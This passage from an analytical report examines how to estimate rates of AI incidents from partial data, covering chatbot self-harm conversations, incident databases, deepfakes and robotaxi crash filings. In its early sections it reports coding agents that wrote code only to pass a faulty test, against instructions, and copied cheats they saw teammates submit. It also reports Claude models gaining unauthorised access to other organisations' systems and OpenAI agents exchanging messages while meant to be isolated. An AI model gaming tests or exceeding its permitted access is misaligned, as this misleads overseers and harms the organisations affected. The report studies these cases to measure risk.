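The simple intervals assume that each run is a separate trial. Repeated runs of one scenario are probably not, because a model that cheats once may find the same shortcut the next time. Statisticians describe this with the correlation ρ between two runs in the same group. If each group has m runs, the variance of the total is the value for independent runs multiplied by

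1 + (m − 1)ρ

With five runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, the variance triples, so 125 runs provide about as much information as 42 independent ones. Testing more scenarios would then help more than repeating the existing ones.

Deployed agents can also influence one another. Vaid gave agents programming problems that each had one faulty test. Agents could honestly submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. They cheated if they wrote code just to pass the test, which the instructions forbade. Of agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

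Some of that difference could arise because certain problems make every agent in a team more likely to cheat. Vaid also planted cheats in the record, which gives better evidence that exposure to cheats itself matters. In the model used for most of the experiments, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. The starting rate was well above 7% because just telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted had already led many of them to cheat.

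In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and Vaid planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% within three rounds on one problem, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on another. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The spread therefore depends heavily on the task and the model. The experiments don't measure how often an outbreak would start in ordinary use, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

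If cheating does spread, the number of incidents becomes much harder to predict. Suppose a deployer runs ten teams of 256 agents, and each agent has a 10% chance of cheating in a given month. The expected number of cheaters is 256. If the agents act independently, the standard deviation is about 15, close to the Poisson model's 16. Suppose instead that each team has a 10% chance of an outbreak, in which all of its agents cheat. The expected number is still 256, but the standard deviation is 243. No agents cheat in about 35% of months, and at least 512 cheat in about 26%. A Poisson interval of roughly 225 to 287 would include only one of the possible results, 256.

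With thousands of separate teams, these outbreaks would largely average out. But a shared cause, such as a faulty update to the model, could raise the cheating rate in every team on the same day, and that increase would not average out. Common-cause variation keeps large countries' Z-scores from growing indefinitely for the same reason.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in tests built by the same partner, whose misconfigured environment was connected to the open internet. The Poisson interval for the expected number of cases, 1.1 to 10.2, assumes that they were independent. But fixing that one fault might have prevented all four, and a similar fault could cause several more.

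Even the right measure of exposure is debatable here. Anthropic found three of the cases among about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, or 21 per million. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found only those three cases and one other that it already knew about, or 0.008 per million. The first rate is more relevant to the danger of an accidental connection, because Claude probably had no chance of making one in most of the other transcripts.

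The unit of counting matters just as much. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation had been exchanging messages. An analyst could record this as one incident or 1,200. Deployers could help by publishing both the number of harmful events and the number of separate causes. Analysts could then calculate intervals from whole groups of related events, which would usually make the intervals wider and a more accurate reflection of the uncertainty.

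## Chatbots and self-harm: estimating exposure from partial data

Gray Swan could give every agent the same number of test runs, but conversations about suicide are private, and usually only the company that runs the chatbot can count them. Mengesha and colleagues try to estimate the number of these conversations from public figures. In their case study, they examine whether chatbots became more or less dangerous between 2024 and 2025 for Americans thinking about suicide or self-harm. They conclude that the total number of harmful replies rose but the rate per conversation fell.

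### Defining the question

Mengesha and colleagues first state exactly what they want to count, in a format called SORT. For this case its four parts are:

- Subject: conversations between people in the United States and chatbots
- Opportunity: the user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm
- Risk event: the chatbot encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them
- Timeframe: one calendar year

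The subject and opportunity together define exposure, and the risk event defines harm. A very narrow question leaves few incidents to count. If an analyst asked only about teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help, most records would narrowly miss the criteria, for example because they involved adults or attempted suicides.

The analyst then grades the evidence for harm and for exposure. At Tier 1, one authoritative source gives the number, as crash filings do for self-driving cars. At Tier 2, the analyst combines several partial sources, or proxies. At Tier 3, experts suggest a plausible range. At Tier 4, the analyst gives no estimate, because the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100. The weaker of the two grades sets the confidence in the result.

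Finally, the two trends place the case in one of four trajectories:

| | Harm per unit of exposure falling | Harm per unit of exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falling | Receding | Concentrating |

A case is unclassifiable if the analyst can't tell the direction of a trend, as happened with several other harms in the paper. The label "mitigating" only requires exposure to grow faster than harm, so the number of people harmed may still be rising.

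### From weekly users to harmful replies

No public source counts these conversations, so the estimate is Tier 2. It starts with ChatGPT's weekly users, takes the 18% who live in the United States, and scales up to all chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Multiplying the user total by this rate, and then by the share of replies that fall short of OpenAI's standard, gives the estimate.

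The first and last months of the study show how this works. The traffic shares of 75% and 63% are the values that reproduce the paper's user totals:

| | January 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users | 140 million | 850 million |
| In the United States (18%) | 25 million | 153 million |
| Users of all chatbots (divided by 75% and 63%) | 34 million | 243 million |
| With signs of suicidal planning each week (0.15%) | 51,000 | 364,000 |
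| Relevant conversations per month | 220,000 | 1.58 million |
| Share with undesired replies | 60% | 8% |
| Conversations with undesired replies | 133,000 | 126,000 |

The monthly figures add up to about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024, of which 2.4 million had undesired replies, and about 12 million in 2025, of which 4 million did.

The annual totals don't show how harm changed during 2025. Mengesha and colleagues put the share of undesired replies at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, following changes to ChatGPT's default model. If users grew steadily over the year, conversations with undesired replies peaked at about 650,000 in July, fell to about 240,000 in August, and by December were slightly below the level of January 2024. About four-fifths of the 4 million for 2025 came from the first seven months. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that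 absolute harm is increasing. This is true of the yearly totals, but on their own assumptions monthly harm was far lower at the end of 2025 than in the middle. They acknowledge that their classifier can't detect a rise and fall within one period.

The estimate of 243 million weekly users is also suspiciously high. Elsewhere, the paper gives the number of American adults who use the internet as about 249 million, so almost all of them would have to use a chatbot every week. Many people probably use more than one chatbot, and the method counts them once for each. This is acceptable if distressed people confide in every chatbot they use, but it overstates exposure if they confide in only one. The method also assumes one relevant conversation per affected user per week, so it undercounts people who have more than one and counts a conversation that runs over several weeks several times.

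### One company's grading

Conversations with undesired replies rose about 1.7-fold while relevant conversations tripled, so the rate fell from 60% to 33%, or to about 0.56 of its earlier value. The paper prints this ratio as 3/1.7, which is 1.76, but its result of 0.55 shows that the fraction should be 1.7/3.

This fall doesn't depend on the number of users at all. The paper calculates harm as

harm = exposure × share of undesired replies

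so dividing harm by exposure just gives back the share of undesired replies. The user numbers, the American share, the traffic figures and the 0.15% all cancel out. If ChatGPT had twice as many American users as the paper assumes, harm and exposure would both double and the rate would stay the same.

The paper's self-driving car case is different because the crash counts come from federal reports and the mileage mostly from industry figures. Crashes rose about 1.9-fold and miles about 3.3-fold, so the rate fell from roughly 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. More reported crashes could have made it rise. In the chatbot case, only OpenAI's grading of its own models could have changed the direction of the rate.

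OpenAI ran an automated evaluation on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The updated GPT-5 model met OpenAI's standard in 91% of them and the earlier GPT-5 in 77%, which the paper rounds to 92% and 80%. The 40% figure for the first nineteen months is for an older model, GPT-4o. There are no data on the models before GPT-4o, so part of the 2024 figure is an assumption.

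OpenAI deliberately chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are therefore probably much too high. If real conversations went wrong a tenth as often as the test ones, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000. The trend would still hold if the test exaggerated the failures of old and new models equally, but it may not have. For example, if OpenAI chose conversations in which older models had failed, any new model would look better on them.

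Some evidence from outside this test supports the improvement. OpenAI estimates that undesired replies about self-harm and suicide became 65% less frequent in real use after its latest changes, close to the 61% fall implied by the rise in test scores from 77% to 91%. But the 65% estimate also comes from OpenAI, and it covers only the improvement since August 2025.

Clinicians who worked with the company reviewed 630 difficult replies and judged that the updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o. The automated scores imply about 85% fewer. With the clinicians' figure, the average rate for 2025 would be 19% to 29% below that of 2024, depending on how good the August model was, instead of 44% below. The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, so even expert grading is uncertain.

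The paper's estimate is also weak because it applies OpenAI's grades to every chatbot. OpenAI's new models cannot have improved the replies of its competitors, which had more than a third of the traffic by late 2025. If the competitors' share of undesired replies had stayed at 60%, the average for 2025 would be about 43%, and some 5 million conversations would have had undesired replies. The grades may not fit all ChatGPT conversations either. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI was starting to send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, so a user in acute distress might not get a reply from the default model.

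Even for ChatGPT, OpenAI's definitions don't quite match the question, which covers anyone seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The 0.15% covers only explicit signs of planning or intent. The risk event is a chatbot encouraging suicidal thoughts or failing to discourage them, while OpenAI counts any reply that doesn't fully meet its standard. A reply that firmly discouraged suicide but left out a crisis line might be undesired under OpenAI's definition without being harmful under the paper's.

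### How certain is "mitigating"?

Mengesha and colleagues use a simulation to show how sure they are of the trajectory. The analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means that the true value has a 95% chance of lying between half and twice the estimate. They chose 2 for both years' harm and 1.5 for both years' exposure, and describe these as rough estimates. The simulation then has four steps:

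1. Draw random values for harm and exposure in each year, using log-normal distributions with the chosen widths.
2. Calculate the change in exposure and the change in harm per unit of exposure.
3. Assign each draw to a trajectory, or to "unclassifiable" if either change is smaller than about 5%.
4. Reduce the weight of all four trajectories if the draws disagree about the direction of a trend, and give the difference to "unclassifiable".

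The published weights are 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating. Solving the formulas directly gives 59%, 31% and 10%.

Most of the unclassifiable weight comes from step 4. The rate falls by more than 5% in about 82% of draws, rises by more than 5% in 14%, and is flat in 4%. The method subtracts 14 from 82 and divides the resulting weight of roughly 69% among the trajectories. The published 58.6% is therefore lower than the simulated probability that the rate fell.

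The simulation draws harm and exposure independently, although one was calculated from the other. A draw can therefore combine too few conversations with too many undesired replies, which makes the rate look more uncertain than it is. But an error in the number of users would change both counts by the same proportion and leave the rate unchanged.

To correct this, an analyst can draw exposure and the undesired share independently and multiply them to get harm. If harm is uncertain by a factor of 2 and exposure accounts for a factor of 1.5, the undesired share must be uncertain by a factor of about 1.75. (The squares of the log factors add, so (ln 2)² − (ln 1.5)² ≈ (ln 1.75)².) The weights then become 80% mitigating, 15% unclassifiable and 5% escalating.

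The corrected result looks firmer, but it depends entirely on the grading. The next table keeps the correction and changes the grading assumptions:

| | Fall in the rate | Mitigating | Unclassifiable | Escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 44% | 58.6% | 31.6% | 9.8% |
| Shared errors in exposure | 44% | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Same, if only ChatGPT improved | 28% | 47% | 42% | 11% |
| Same, with the clinicians' figure for all chatbots | 19–29% | 27–49% | 40–61% | 11% |

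"Mitigating" remains more likely than "escalating" in every row, so the paper's conclusion is a reasonable best guess. But the choice of grader changes the weights more than the shared errors do, and none of the uncertainty factors comes from data, so 58.6% is not a measured probability.

### OpenAI and Character.AI

The case study combines all chatbots, but comparing deployers requires a separate rate for each. Lawsuits are the easiest events for outsiders to see. OpenAI faces "a string of lawsuits" over the harm or deaths of young people, according to ABC11's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, agreed with Google in January 2026 to settle lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and mental health, according to a CNN report cited by Mengesha and colleagues.

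The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of harm. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. In such cases, outsiders can learn of the chatbot's role only if someone finds the conversations afterwards. The number of suits can also jump without any change in the chatbot. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that a court had coordinated several cases into one California proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file a number of new ones.

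Even with a perfect count of cases, the ranking of the two companies would depend on the unit of exposure. Character.AI had 45 million monthly users in 2025, against ChatGPT's 850 million weekly users at the end of that year. But its characters are popular with teenagers, who figure in most of the well-known suicide cases. The last column of this table shows how many cases OpenAI would need for each Character.AI case before the two rates were equal:

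| Exposure | ChatGPT | Character.AI | Cases needed for equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 850 million | 45 million | 19 |
| Teenage users, if they are 5% and 40% of the total | 42.5 million | 18 million | 2.4 |
| Hours of teenage use a day, at 15 minutes and 1 hour each | 10.6 million | 18 million | 0.6 |

The teenage shares and Character.AI's hour a day are invented for illustration. The 15 minutes come from OpenAI's first report on teenage use, which put the average below that, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). If OpenAI had ten cases for every one at Character.AI, Character.AI would have the higher rate per user, but OpenAI would have the higher rate per teenager and a much higher rate per hour.

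An average of 15 minutes is also a poor guide to the teenagers at greatest risk. OpenAI reports that fewer than 2% of teenagers use ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch. If 2% did so every day, they would account for about a quarter of all teenage use. Risk can build up over a long conversation. If each message had a 0.1% chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one would be 1% in a conversation of 10 messages and 63% in a conversation of 1,000. Some of the people who died had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot. Older models also became less reliable as conversations grew longer, although OpenAI estimates that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable in a test of long conversations.

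Hours may not be the fairest unit, however. If a companion app harms teenagers by keeping them online for hours and away from other people, the hours that cause the harm also increase the denominator and make the app look safer. A parent deciding whether to allow an app would want the rate per teenage user, while an engineer comparing two versions of a model would probably prefer the rate per message or per relevant conversation.

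The choice of unit also affects trends. The Asia Business Daily's *ChatGPT Daily Messages Surge Sixfold... Minor-Only Version Launching End of This Month* reports that daily messages on ChatGPT rose nearly sixfold in a year, in a study covering May 2024 to June 2025. By the case study's figures, weekly users rose a little less than threefold from June to June. Messages per user therefore roughly doubled, so if incidents per user had stayed constant, incidents per message would have roughly halved.

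### Figures that could be compared

OpenAI's prevalence figures show how two companies might publish numbers that look comparable but aren't. Besides the 0.15% of weekly users, OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The message figure includes implicit signs, which the user figure excludes. If a competitor with identical users published only the message figure, its users would seem to be in distress a third as often.

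Two companies with different detectors could also report very different shares of suicidal messages, even if their users were alike. Suppose 500 messages in a million show suicidal intent. A detector that finds 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will flag about 1,400 messages, almost three times the true number. OpenAI acknowledges having to tolerate some false alarms to find enough of the real cases.

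As of May 2026, Google had not published the share of Gemini users who have such conversations, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Surveys can at least supply a denominator for teenagers. A Pew survey found that 59% of American teenagers use ChatGPT, 23% Gemini, 20% Meta AI and 3% Anthropic's Claude, according to Gizmodo's *64% of Teens Say They Use AI Chatbots*. If cases depended only on the number of teenage users, we would expect about twenty involving ChatGPT for every one involving Claude. But the survey doesn't show how many of these teenagers talk to chatbots about suicide, and many may use them only for homework.

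OpenAI's update of February 2026 reports more than 900 million weekly users, but no new share of users in distress. If the share were still 0.15%, about 1.35 million people a week would show signs of suicidal planning. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, from October 2026, puts the number of users at 1.2 billion. Applying the old share to this figure would be riskier, because the users may have changed since 2025. Even a new share might not be comparable with the old one, as OpenAI warned in 2025. To link the two, OpenAI would need to apply its old and new methods to the same period at least once.

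Independent tests don't rely on a company to assess its own product, but they don't measure ordinary use. In a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, more than half of 1,200 prompts to ChatGPT led to harmful content, according to The Jed Foundation's *When AI Hurts the Youth It Claims to Help*. This is close to the 60% that the case study uses for GPT-4o, but the similarity means little because the test also covered eating disorders and drug use.

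Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* is a more recent test of the version of ChatGPT for under-18s, which OpenAI launched in August 2026. It reports on more than 4,000 prompts from before and after the launch. Some protections worked, such as refusing explicit sexual roleplay, but others failed or got worse. The testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parent accounts, and no parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied that linking accounts can take hours and that much of the testing may have finished before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media, the charity behind the test, answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, as Geo News reports.

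The dispute concerns one safeguard tested on a small number of artificial accounts, and neither side has evidence of how often alerts are missed among real teenagers. OpenAI could calculate that rate by having outside clinicians read a random sample of teenagers' conversations, with names removed, and identify those that needed an alert, then counting how many of those did not produce one. *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, from the Youth AI Safety Institute, reports that the company has promised new evaluations for under-18s. If the same clinicians graded samples of other developers' conversations by the same rules, the rates could be compared without guessing the number of users.

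## Public incident databases: counts without exposure

Until AI companies let outsiders grade random samples of their conversations, most researchers and journalists can only count the harm that reaches the news. Two public databases, the Responsible AI Collaborative's AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), do this for AI as a whole. Neither measures how much people use the systems involved.

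### How the databases collect cases

AIID relies on people to send in reports, mostly news articles. Its editors look for alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had sent 84% of its 5,866 submissions. Most contributors submit an article when they happen to come across one, so the count depends partly on what a small group of people read.

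AIM finds and classifies incidents automatically. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events, about 1,000 of which concern AI. Language models sort these into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which could have caused harm) and unrelated events. The system then compares each new incident or hazard with the ten most similar ones on record, using a model to determine whether they belong together.

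AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, and a later article is likely to become a separate entry. A death that leads to a lawsuit may make the news when the family sues, when a judge rules and when the company settles, so it could appear as several entries.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the latest yearly count for AIID at 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. For AIM, the report gives monthly figures, with a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326. That average corresponds to about 3,900 incidents a year, more than ten times AIID's count, so the choice of database changes the number of incidents far more than a year of growth does.

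Both series can also change after publication. AIID's editors keep adding incidents to earlier years. The OECD switched to its current method in November 2024 and then began reclassifying older events, so a trend that crosses that date may partly reflect the new method.

### What one entry can contain

Mengesha and colleagues searched AIID for chatbots that had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide, and 12 for 2025. Using a language model, they estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm. Nearly all of these came from two entries, one about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and one about chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. The number of entries rose sixfold from 2024 to 2025, while the estimated number of cases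 rose at least 5,000-fold.

AIM had the opposite problem. A similar search found 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but many were duplicates or general articles about the risk. Removing these left one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025.

Entries also differ in severity. The AI Incident Database (AIID)'s *Tesla* page lists a crash that killed a driver and the poor performance of Tesla's factory robots as one incident each. Weighting incidents by severity would help, but even experts disagree about the weights. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently rated ten AIID incidents for ten kinds of harm. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ten incidents are a small sample, but agreement this low is a weak basis for saying that one company's incidents were twice as serious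 as another's.

### Rankings of companies

Several organisations have nevertheless ranked companies by their number of AIID incidents. Surfshark's *A third of all AI incidents since 2010 linked to 5 companies* (2023) counted incidents up to June 2023 and put Facebook first with 48, then Tesla with 40, OpenAI with 39, Google with 33 and Amazon with 24. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, in a later, undated ranking, put OpenAI first with 14% of incidents and Meta, Facebook's owner, second with 10%. These percentages cover only incidents involving the ten most frequently reported developers.

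OpenAI's count rose sharply in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. It would probably have risen sharply however safe the chatbot was, because the company had far more users. The order at the top of the 2023 list also means little. If incidents follow the Poisson model, the difference between Facebook's 48 incidents and Tesla's 40 has a standard deviation of about 9, so chance alone could explain it.

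The developer is unknown in almost half of the incidents, so a ranking of developers by incident count leaves them out. Suppose 100 incidents include 14 from one company, 10 from another and 50 from unknown developers. The second company would take the lead if it were responsible for five more of those 50 than the first.

News reports also tend to name whichever company is most visible. Daniel Atherton of AIID told TIME that Meta "gets implicated" when scams circulate on Facebook or Instagram, while nobody reports which tools the scammers used. Surfshark counts a company whether it developed the system or deployed it, so a platform that hosts a fake video and the developer of a faulty chatbot appear on the same list.

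A ranking of companies by incident count can show which ones journalists connect with AI harm, but not whose systems are more dangerous. It can still give a regulator a reason to ask those companies for usage figures.

### A test against official crash reports

News-based counts are easiest to check where an official count exists. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these filings with the self-driving incidents in AIID, month by month. They describe the period as 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, although those dates span 74 months.

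AIID had between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while California had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, so one explains about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Allowing for late news reports raised the correlation to at most 0.199, with a lag of two months, and it was not statistically significant at any lag.

Small numbers explain part of the low correlation. Suppose California's filings average 9 a month with a standard deviation of 5, and every collision has the same one-in-fifteen chance of reaching AIID. The database would then have 0.6 incidents a month, which is its actual average for self-driving cars, and the correlation would be only about 0.4. But the observed correlation, 0.123 over 85 months, is compatible with a true value of at most about 0.33, so small numbers are probably not the whole explanation. AIID's series also seems to include supervised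 Teslas and some crashes outside California, which the paper excludes only later.

Abraham and colleagues also used each series to sort the months into six phases, such as "rare occurrence", "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated". The two series gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore

(0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

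This is close to zero, partly because AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months. The method puts all such months in a phase that never occurs in California's filings, so they could not match. In the other 39 months, the phases agreed about 13 times, against roughly 8 expected by chance, which is better but still poor.

The clearest failure involves Cruise, a robotaxi company that suspended its service in October 2023 after one of its cars hit and dragged a pedestrian. Cruise had been filing six to eight collision reports a month, and the number fell almost to zero. An algorithm that detects sudden changes found this break in Cruise's filings but none at that time in AIID's news-based count, which barely changed even though a large fleet had left the road.

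For December 2020 to November 2024, the researchers could also divide AIID's incidents by the miles driven in California. The raw count was flat, while the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. They took this to mean that incidents continued because mileage grew, not because driving became more dangerous. That may be right, but the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). With no real trend, chance would produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time. The paper also mentions a declining trend with p below 0.001, apparently from a different model, so the strength of the evidence depends on the method. Current robotaxi rates are a better guide because they use each company's own mileage.

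### When use grows quickly

A flat count is easy to misread when mileage is growing, and a rising count is worse. Suppose a chatbot has 10 recorded incidents per million uses every year, while its use grows from 10 million to 30 million and then 90 million. The counts are 100, 300 and 900, although the system has not changed. The excess in the third year depends entirely on the baseline:

| Baseline for the third year | Expected | Excess | P-score |
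|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest earlier year | 100 | 800 | 800% |
| Mean of the two earlier years | 200 | 700 | 350% |
| Straight line through the two earlier years | 500 | 400 | 80% |
| Continued tripling | 900 | 0 | 0% |
| Past rate × actual use | 900 | 0 | 0% |

Using the year with the fewest incidents as the baseline gives the largest false alarm, because for a growing AI system that is usually just the year with the fewest users. The low-quantile baseline for deaths works on the same principle, but a country's population changes little from year to year, so a week with few deaths is one with less disease.

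Continued tripling gives the right answer here only because use tripled again. Suppose instead that use grew to 45 million in the third year and the system became twice as harmful. The count would still be 900, and the tripling baseline would still show no excess. Based on actual use, the expected count would be 450, and the excess would be 100%. No baseline made from past counts can distinguish these two cases.

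The same reasoning applies to the 55% rise in AIID's count. If people used AI more than 55% more in 2025 than in 2024, the database recorded fewer incidents per use. This is quite possible, since relevant chatbot conversations triple in the self-harm estimate by Mengesha and colleagues. But a lower rate of entries would not prove that AI had become safer, because volunteers and human editors may be unable to keep up with a rapid increase in reports.

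Comparing shares is one way to avoid the problem of total growth. The OECD paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. This shows how attention moves between themes, but a theme's share can fall while the harm grows. If privacy incidents rise from 100 out of 1,000 to 150 out of 3,000, their share halves even though their number rises by 50%.

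### Deepfakes and the standardised score

Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues had to find a substitute for exposure. They used GitHub, a website where programmers share code and can mark projects they like with a star. Their method, applied to 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, has four main steps:

1. Add up the stars of eight popular deepfake projects, with the weight of each star halving every 24 months. The total serves as exposure.
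2. Fit a regression to the monthly incidents, with exposure as the offset. Include Google searches for "deepfake", to adjust for public attention, and a curve over time.
3. Subtract the logarithm of the expected incidents from the logarithm of the actual incidents, and express the result in standard deviations.
4. Search for dates on which the average of this score changes.

The main analysis finds a break in March 2022. Over the next 43 months, the score averages 0.43 standard deviations above the baseline. The paper concludes that deepfake harm moved permanently to a higher level, which it calls "endemic unmitigated".

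Repeating the analysis with other settings produced a lasting rise each time, but its date changed. In these tests, the break came in February 2022 with half-lives of 6 and 12 months, and in September 2021 with the original 24 months. Incidents were still rare around then. AIID had about 5 in the fifteen months before October 2021 and about 10 in the fifteen months after, so a few extra news stories could shift the break.

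GitHub stars are also a weak measure of exposure. A programmer may star a project and never run it, and a criminal may make thousands of videos with one program or use a commercial service that isn't on GitHub.

The score itself says little about the amount of harm. The paper also divides the series into five shorter periods, which makes this clear:

| | Incidents per month | Score |
|---|---|---|
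| March 2017 to June 2020 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| July 2020 to September 2021 | 0.3 | −1.01 |
| October 2021 to December 2022 | 0.7 | −0.05 |
| January 2023 to January 2025 | 6.7 | 0.69 |
| February to September 2025 | 13.2 | 0.05 |

The last period has 66 times as many incidents a month as the first, but almost the same score. Between the last two periods, incidents doubled and the score fell nearly to average. The researchers attribute the drop to growth in GitHub stars, and leave open whether the risk returned to normal or the denominator outgrew the count. The curve over time also lets the expected number rise along with the actual number, so steady growth in harm can disappear from the score. Every incident has equal weight, whether it is an academic demonstration or a fraud worth millions.

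Like EuroMOMO's Z-scores, the score depends on normal variation, so it can't be compared with a score from another field. If the logarithm in step 3 has a standard deviation of 0.5, a score of 0.43 means 24% more incidents than expected. If the standard deviation is 2, the same score means 136% more.

### The case for expert judgement

Abraham and colleagues call their own statistical pipeline inadequate for judging risk and want expert panels to use its scores as one source among several. During the pandemic, governments had to act before they had reliable case counts, so they relied on rough judgments of which phase an epidemic was in. Similarly, an AI regulator might only watch a harm that experts placed in the "rare" phase, but investigate at once if they placed it in "rapid expansion".

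To show how this could work, they read the self-driving reports in AIID without using California's data and picked out three events: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, an early Cruise crash in June 2022, and the Cruise accident of October 2023. A reader who knows the industry can tell from these when companies started or stopped driving in California, including Cruise's departure, which the algorithm missed.

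This is a sensible use of incident reports, because their text contains much more information than their number does. But the test wasn't blind, since the researchers already knew what had happened to Cruise and had seen the official filings. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that incidents mainly follow mileage. An increase in danger is what a regulator would worry about most, and that assumption leaves it out. They accept that their reading finds changes in deployment, not in risk.

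Such judgements are in demand. An AIID blog post called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later The Guardian reported that a "study" had found it on an industrial scale. An expert panel that published its reasons would be a better source for that headline than a blog post, even if it gave no rate.

### Fields with no agreed unit of exposure

Better data alone would not establish the incident rate in many fields, because people disagree about what to count. Santoro gives hiring as an example. About 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to manage job applications, but nobody knows how many individual decisions the software influences. Employers don't have to disclose this, and vendors don't publish it.

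The share of companies using the software is nearly useless as a denominator once it approaches 100%, because it can hardly grow any further even if each company uses the software more. If each company screens twice as many people by software, incidents per company will tend to double even if every decision is as good as before.

As with chatbots, the choice of unit can change which of two vendors looks worse. In this invented example, a wrongful rejection is one that the software made for an unlawful reason:

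| | Vendor P | Vendor Q |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections | 80 | 30 |
| Employers | 40 | 10 |
| Applications screened | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Rejections without human review | 1,600,000 | 200,000 |
| Wrongful rejections per employer | 2 | 3 |
| Per million applications | 40 | 30 |
| Per million rejections without review | 50 | 150 |

Vendor Q looks worse per employer and per automatic rejection, but better per application. An applicant would care most about the rate per application. Someone judging how reliable the software is when it rejects people on its own would use the last row, where Q is three times as bad.

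Police use of facial recognition is a real example. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the share of US jurisdictions using it rose from 25% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, though they extrapolated from data that end in 2020. Over the same period, police searches on one commercial system doubled. If the number of wrongful arrests had stayed constant and searches had doubled on every system, wrongful arrests per jurisdiction using the technology would have fallen by about 7%, while wrongful arrests per search would have halved.

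In healthcare, the rate per model output, per clinical decision and per patient encounter can differ more than a hundredfold, as the hospital example at the start showed. Santoro adds that outputs, decisions and encounters differ in how easily a hospital can measure them. One stay can trigger hundreds of outputs that no doctor sees. Decisions in which a doctor responds to an AI recommendation are closer to the point where AI affects care, but most electronic health records don't mark them. Encounters are the easiest to estimate, but counting them treats a patient whose scan was only sorted in a queue by AI the same as a patient whose diagnosis depended on AI.

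Even with a perfect count of decisions, a rate of 0.6 harms per thousand AI-assisted decisions could be good or bad, because patients come to harm without AI too. Judging the AI requires a comparison with similar patients whose doctors worked without it.

### Deliberate misuse

Exposure to deliberate misuse is even harder to measure, because the people who create the exposure try to hide it. Unlike robotaxi companies, which log their miles, criminals don't publish how many fake videos they send to potential victims, and few people report a scam that failed. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for either of the two kinds of attack they examined in most detail.

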